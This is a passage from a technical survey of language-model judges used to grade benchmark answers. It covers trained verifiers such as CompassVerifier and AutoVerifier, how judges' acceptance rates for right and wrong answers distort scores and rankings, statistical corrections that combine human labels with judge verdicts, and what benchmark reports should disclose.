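Training can target the mistakes that prompted models share. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models to questions from existing benchmarks. Three Qwen 2.5 models graded the responses against reference answers, and the researchers discarded those on which all three agreed, as too easy to be useful for training. DeepSeek V3 then graded the rest with several prompts that asked for reasoning. If its verdicts on a response agreed, the response went into the training set with that verdict as its label. People graded about 5,000 of the responses still in dispute, and 2,817 of these became a test set called VerifierBench.

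DeepSeek V3 labelled the 54,420 training examples from this process, so models trained on them alone would have learned any mistake it made consistently. To counter this, experts checked 5,000 of the examples and recorded why verdicts had gone wrong. The researchers turned the recurring causes into templates and used them to generate 24,294 more examples. They also added 18,118 examples in which the same answer appears in different mathematical forms. They then trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on all 96,832 examples in a single pass.

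The verifier chooses among three labels:

- **Correct:** the final answer matches the reference, even if the units or the form of an expression differ.
- **Incorrect:** the final answer doesn't match, or it breaks a requirement of the question. An equivalent formula fails if the question asked for the simplest form.
- **Invalid:** the response breaks off, repeats itself endlessly or refuses to answer.

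The human annotators also used "invalid" when part of the question or reference was missing. This is close to a grade for faulty questions, which SimpleQA's rules lack. But the prompt for general models leaves out this use and tells the judge never to challenge the question or the reference, so the judge has little reason to report a fault.

The table gives accuracy on VerifierBench, with "invalid" counted as incorrect. The average covers mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science, and the last column covers answers in the form of short text:

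| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge | Average of four areas | Short text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 53.0 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 63.9 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek V3, prompted | 69.4 | 80.6 | 79.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 66.6 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 76.3 | 87.9 | 85.0 | 78.8 |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 79.4 | 92.8 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
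| CompassVerifier 32B | 84.1 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 88.4 |

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by almost 30 points. The gain was also large when models had to distinguish all three labels. On that task, the 32B verifier reached a macro-F1 of 88.3, compared with 67.8 for GPT-4.1, because general models often missed responses that broke off or repeated themselves.

The selection of test items exaggerates the trained verifiers' advantage. VerifierBench consists mostly of responses on which prompted judges had already disagreed, and marking every response incorrect would give an accuracy of about 61%, slightly higher than the prompted Qwen model's. Most answers on an ordinary benchmark are easier to grade. If only one in twenty were as hard to grade as those in VerifierBench, and both judges graded the rest equally well, the 32B verifier's lead over GPT-4.1 would shrink from 9.7 points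 to about half a point. The general models also had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

Liu and colleagues then tested the verifiers on the hard part of VerifyBench, a set that other researchers had built. The 32B version kept part of its lead over DeepSeek V3, grading 89.7% of the answers correctly against 81.8%.

### AutoVerifier: adding rules around a fixed model

Retraining a verifier for every new kind of mistake is laborious, and nobody can read the rules it has learned by inspecting its weights. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) instead leave the judge, GPT-5.4-Mini, unchanged and write the corrections down outside the model.

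The researchers first ran the judge on 5,000 answers with known labels. GPT-5.5 then grouped the judge's recurring errors and drafted a "rule card" for each group, stating when the rule applies, how to compare the answers and when to give no verdict, with examples and counterexamples. If a program could carry out the comparison, the card became code that returns correct, incorrect or no verdict. Otherwise it became advice in the judge's prompt. The researchers tested each piece of code on the same 5,000 answers and added it to the library only if it caused no new errors. After ten rounds, the library contained 63 rules. In use, the code runs first, and the judge sees only the answers on which no rule gives a verdict.

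One revision concerned a question about a maize plant's genotype. The reference answer was "AaCCRr" and the candidate answer was "AaCCrr", a different genotype. The existing code ignored capitalization, as string measures usually do, so it risked treating the two as equal. The new rule preserves capitalization in identifiers of this kind and marks the candidate answer incorrect.

Numerical tolerance is harder because the right rule depends on the question. If the reference answer is 1 + π, 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem. The CompassVerifier test set excludes numerical answers with unclear tolerances. Zhao and colleagues instead treat the tolerance as an unstated assumption of the people who labelled the answers, and try to infer it from the judge's recurring errors. Each of their numerical rules contains a fixed tolerance and the conditions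 for using it. For a torque of "6.79Nm", one rule accepts "6.79" without the unit if the question specifies newton metres. If the response ends with several different numbers, the rule gives no verdict and the judge decides.

The method learns what earlier annotators accepted as correct, and those standards may not suit a new benchmark. SimpleQA Verified avoids this problem by specifying acceptable ranges, but someone has to set each range.

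AutoVerifier's headline accuracy of 93.05% is a macro average, meaning the plain mean of its results on four test sets, whatever their size:

| Test set | Answers | CompassVerifier 32B | GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompt | AutoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench | 2,000 | 92.55 | 96.30 | 96.75 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 978 | 87.90 | 90.29 | 92.43 |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | 86.24 | 86.76 | 89.92 |
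| VerifierBench | 2,817 | 90.80 | 90.77 | 93.11 |
| Macro average | | 89.37 | 91.03 | 93.05 |

Weighted by size, accuracy is 92.95%. That is two points higher than with the plain prompt and removes a little over a fifth of the errors. Nearly all of the gain comes from the code, since the improved prompt alone reached 91.29%. The code settled 32% of the answers without a call to the judge and corrected 149 of the judge's mistakes. Putting generic exact-match rules in front of the judge instead lowered accuracy slightly.

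The abstract's claim of beating earlier verifiers "by a large margin" is too strong. CoSineVerifier, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that can run calculations, came within 0.6 points on each of the three test sets with results for it. The code's record also looks almost too good, because it never disagreed with a label in 2,665 decisions, yet when the researchers examined 80 of the remaining disagreements, they attributed 53 to ambiguity or doubtful labels. Perhaps the rules apply only to the clearest cases, but a test on freshly collected answers would settle this better.

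The table also shows that GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model with an ordinary prompt, matched CompassVerifier 32B on CompassVerifier's own test set and beat it on the other three. Trained verifiers had a clear advantage over the general models of 2024 and early 2025, but within about a year a newer general model had caught up.

### Factual questions

These test sets lean towards mathematics, science and logic puzzles, and only 97 of VerifierBench's 2,817 items come from SimpleQA. Much of the progress is in judging equivalent formulas, units, intervals and long sequences, which matter little when the answer is a person's name. The short-text column in the CompassVerifier table is a better guide to factual questions. In that column, the 32B version led GPT-4.1 by only 5.3 points, and the 3B version trailed it by 4.3. In *QAEval*, Yue, Mao and colleagues trained an evaluator specifically for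 question answering, with one dataset for extracting short answers and another for scoring them.

AutoVerifier's code is designed to return no verdict when a match depends on an alias or a synonym, so "Jicheng" for "Peking" would go to the judge model. Reasoning can't help a judge that never learned that Jicheng is an old name for Peking, and voting helps only if most of the judges learned it. Training a verifier largely on formulas wouldn't necessarily teach it the name.

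Reasoning, voting and trained verifiers can fail for a different reason when the reference is outdated. Suppose the reference for Ohio's largest city is still Cleveland and the system answers "Columbus". Reasoning can lead the judge to accept the answer if the prompt allows it to use its own knowledge, as Zephyr's did, but under a strict prompt it should only make the rejection more careful. If CLEV's first two judges follow the reference, they both reject the answer and CLEV doesn't call the third. CompassVerifier learned from verdicts that treated the reference as correct. AutoVerifier may reject "Columbus" without using a model, because one of its rules fails short answers that name a different thing from the reference. Correcting this error requires a better reference or outside evidence, such as FactForm's note from Wikipedia.

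## What grading errors do to scores, rankings and confidence

Some grading errors survive every remedy. As in the leniency model, a system's measured score depends on its true accuracy, a, and on the shares of its right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, here called t and f:

measured score = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Suppose a system answers 70% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 3% of its wrong ones. The measured score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.569, about 13 points too low.

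Solving the equation for a gives a correction:

a = (measured score − f) / (t − f)

Here that is (0.569 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.70. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The formula works only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (t is greater than f) and if t and f are the judge's rates for the particular system being graded. If t and f were equal, every system would get the same measured score whatever its accuracy. In practice researchers estimate t and f from a sample that people have graded, and dividing by t − f magnifies any mistake. An error of one point in the measured score becomes 1.3 points when t − f is 0.77, and five points when it is 0.2.

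### How a weaker system can come first

If t and f are the same for two systems, A and B, the difference between their measured scores is

(a_A − a_B) · (t − f)

The judge makes the gap smaller but leaves the order alone. The order can change when the rates differ, for example because one system words its answers more like the references:

| System | True accuracy | t | f | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
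| Stronger system | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.569 |
| Weaker system, same rates | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.531 |
| Weaker system, wording close to the references | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.628 |

In the last row, the weaker system scores almost six points higher, though it is really five points worse. A smaller difference in t can also reverse the ranking. If t is 0.95 for the weaker system, the stronger one comes second whenever its t is below about 0.88. Something similar happened in EVOUNA, where the judge's many false rejections put Bing Chat last, although people ranked it first.

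Estimating t and f once and using them to correct every score avoids the expense of hand-grading answers from every system. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that these rates stay the same when the judge and its prompt do. If the rates differ between systems, a shared correction can't repair the ranking, because it divides the measured gap by t − f, which widens the gap but never reverses it. Correcting both scores with the weaker system's rates puts the stronger system at 0.586, so it trails by 6.4 points instead of 5.9.

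### A reversal on biology questions

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each question and a system's reasoning, but neither a reference answer nor the letter the system had chosen. It had to say whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Since the questions are multiple choice, Fiedler could calculate the true accuracy from the answer key. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

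| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Right answers accepted | 74.6 | 98.8 | −24.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2 | 60.5 | +4.7 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's rates for both | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| PPI++, with labels for each system | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 |

(The last two rows give medians over resampled data, so the differences don't always match exactly.)

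The shared correction made the wrong result look more convincing, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points. Even when corrected with its own rates, Qwen's score was 14 points too low. Fiedler had estimated those rates on a third of the questions, and on the rest the judge scored Qwen about five points lower than the rates predicted. The correction divides by t − f, which was 0.38 for Qwen, so it enlarged that five-point gap to 14 points.

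PPI++ starts from accuracy on the answers with known labels, h, and adjusts it:

a = h + λ · (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the labelled answers)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to correctness, which limits the harm a poor judge can do. PPI++ got the order right here, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not include the true difference of 4.8.

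This judge was unusually poor. Its t − f (called Pc in the leniency model) was only 0.09 for Gemma, while the reference-based judges compared earlier had values between 0.73 and 0.87. A reversal this large is unlikely with good references, but small leads could still be reversed. On the mathematics questions, the same judge distinguished right from wrong answers much better. The two systems were practically tied on these questions, but the judge still put Qwen 4.6 points ahead, and the shared correction increased that lead to 8.9 points.

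Two systems' scores can be wrong even when the gap between them is correct. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the systems at 72.3% and 69.8%, when their true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were about 39 points too high, but the gap was almost exactly right. Fiedler attributes this to luck. For a judge this weak, with identical error rates for both systems, the formula predicts a gap of less than half a point.

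### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

If people have to grade some answers anyway, the judge may not be worth using. Suppose people grade 200 answers from the system with 70% accuracy, and the judge grades 1,000 others. Estimating t and f from the 200 and applying the correction gives a 95% margin of error of about ±7.4 points, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula. Using the 200 human grades alone gives ±6.4.

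Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than human grading alone. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate, even if it can grade an unlimited number of answers. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps for systems that score between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was good enough.

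The correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge, although a random sample of labels also gives a direct estimate of the system's accuracy. Maximum likelihood uses the labels for both purposes, by finding the values of a, t and f that make all the observed verdicts most probable. In the example above, it would reduce the margin to about ±4.8 points. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on t and f and call the result constrained maximum likelihood. They estimate a system's failure rate, but the same method works for accuracy.

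The human-graded answers fall into four groups: right and accepted (n₁₁), right and rejected (n₁₀), wrong and accepted (n₀₁), and wrong and rejected (n₀₀). Among the answers that only the judge has graded, it accepts N₁ and rejects N₀. With m = a·t + (1 − a)·f for the measured score, the method maximises

n₁₁ log(a·t) + n₁₀ log(a(1 − t)) + n₀₁ log((1 − a)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − a)(1 − f)) + N₁ log(m) + N₀ log(1 − m)

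It also keeps t and f within 75% intervals calculated from the human-graded answers. If people marked 35 answers right and the judge accepted 28 of them, t would have to lie between about 0.71 and 0.86. These limits stop a small sample from producing extreme estimates, but introduce a slight bias. They add no outside information about the judge, because they come from labels that the formula already uses. Shen and colleagues concede that their theory, which treats t and f as fixed in advance, doesn't cover this double use.

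The method needs human labels for a random sample of each system's answers, and many more verdicts from the judge on answers by the same system. It assumes that the human labels are correct, that answers are independent, and that the judge has the same error rates on both sets. In one simulation, the system was right half the time, the judge graded both kinds of answer with 90% accuracy, and it graded 10,000 answers. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points. The first and last columns of errors come from standard formulas, the last of which is exact only for large samples:

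| Human labels | Human labels alone | Constrained maximum likelihood | Without the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from combining the two sets of verdicts, and the limits add little. On real data, Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to 9% lower than competing methods, about the same improvement as adding 10% more human labels. Dividing the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each, lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%. Those tests covered toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe responses, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for question answering.

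The method can also fail badly when a system is nearly always right. In a simulation with 99% accuracy, an excellent judge and 25 human labels, the typical error was 12 points. Counting the human labels alone would have given an error of about two points. With so few wrong answers, the human sample often contains none, which leaves the method no data for estimating f.

### When the system's prompt changes

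Even for a single system, the share of right answers that a grader accepts can change when researchers reword the system's prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains earlier findings that small changes in wording greatly affect a model's score. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 differently worded prompts, and compared rule-based scoring with scoring by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language-model judge that saw the correct answer.

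On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, rule-based scores for Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper also says that the judge's scores ranged over 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. It probably means 1.7.)

Rankings became more stable too. The table shows how similarly two prompts ranked the same models, averaged over all pairs of prompts, where 1 means an identical order:

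| Benchmark | Models | Rule-based scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH hardly changed because its rules already recognised equivalent expressions, so most of the instability elsewhere seems to come from poor rules. On the multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), however, some of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answer. The rule-based method there compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer options, whereas the judge graded a written answer.

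The prompt wording still affected individual answers. People graded the answers one model gave under all 12 prompts to 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. Its total score can stay steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A steady score can also be inaccurate, as when a judge rejects the same right answers under every prompt.

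### Choosing a confidence rule

Grading errors can also affect when a system should withhold an answer. Some systems state the probability that each answer is right, and an application can discard answers whose probability falls below a threshold. These probabilities are often too high or too low, so developers compare several ways of adjusting them, called confidence rules, and keep the rule with the lowest Brier score. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the answer is labeled right and 0 if it is labeled wrong.

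Feng and colleagues show exactly how a grading error changes the comparison. Suppose rules A and B assign probabilities p_A and p_B to an answer, its true label is y, and the grader gives it s. Expanding the squares gives

[(p_A − s)² − (p_B − s)²] − [(p_A − y)² − (p_B − y)²] = −2(p_A − p_B)(s − y)

The right-hand side is how much this answer shifts the comparison. It is zero if the grade is correct or the two rules agree. Otherwise it is proportional to the difference in confidence. In one case, an adjusted rule gave a right answer a confidence of 0.72, the system's own confidence was 1.00, and exact match marked the answer wrong. The shift is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, in favour of the less confident rule. When a grader mostly rejects right answers, such shifts add up and favour rules that are too cautious.

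To see how much grading errors matter, researchers had two models answer questions from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and state their confidence. They used exact-match labels both to fit rules for adjusting that confidence and to choose a rule for each model and dataset. Two people then graded the answers to 90 held-out questions, with a third settling disagreements, which left 141 answers with a clear verdict. Scored against exact-match labels, the adjusted confidence had a Brier score 0.239 better than the unadjusted confidence, but against the human labels it was 0.103 worse (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 answers that the human graders judged right and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong.

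At a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules accepted 57 fewer right answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, but only eight fewer wrong ones. Exact match caused harm at two steps, because its labels were used both to adjust the rules and to choose between them.

The result was weaker when the researchers repeated the test on new questions, with one rule for all models and datasets. On 144 answers, the chosen rule was 0.121 better by exact match and 0.017 worse by human labels. The interval for the 0.017 ran from −0.031 to 0.060, so the rule may have done no harm. The difference was clear only when the researchers also counted 32 refusals to answer as failures.

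Language-model judges cause fewer problems than exact match, but they still cause some. On the pilot answers, all three judges that saw only the references chose the same rule as people did. On the fresh questions, all three chose a different rule from people, though the resulting loss was at most 0.017. FactForm matched people's choice on both sets, but its designers had used those answers to develop it.

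In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about ranking confidence methods by AUROC. Grading errors unrelated to a method's confidence scores add noise without favouring any method, but errors that depend on something that also affects those scores, such as answer length, can change the ranking. A method that simply treated longer answers as less certain did quite well under several word-overlap measures, which penalise long answers, but came last under language-model judges. Of the grading methods, these judges were the least affected by length, but they could still favour a confidence method that uses the same model as the judge, since the two might make the same mistakes.

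### What a benchmark report should state

Readers need to know the judge's name and version, its full prompt, and whether it was given a reference answer. They also need to know whether "correct" means that an answer is true or that it agrees with the reference, and which of these the human graders checked.

For each system, the report should give t and f, with their margins of error and the number of human-graded answers behind them. An overall agreement figure can't replace these, because it doesn't show whether the judge treats the systems differently. Fiedler also asks reports to give the difference in t − f between systems and to say whether the scores are raw or corrected. If they are corrected, readers need to know the method and whether the systems share one set of error rates. The report should also explain what each margin of error covers, since one that reflects only the choice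 of questions leaves out the judge's mistakes.

The smaller the human check, the larger a lead must be for the benchmark to support it. If t is about 0.9, grading 140 right answers from each of two systems gives each system's t a margin of error of about ±5 points, and the difference between them a margin of about ±7. In the ranking example, a difference of just under seven points was enough to hide a real lead of five. A report with a check of that size shouldn't call one system better because it leads by a few points.
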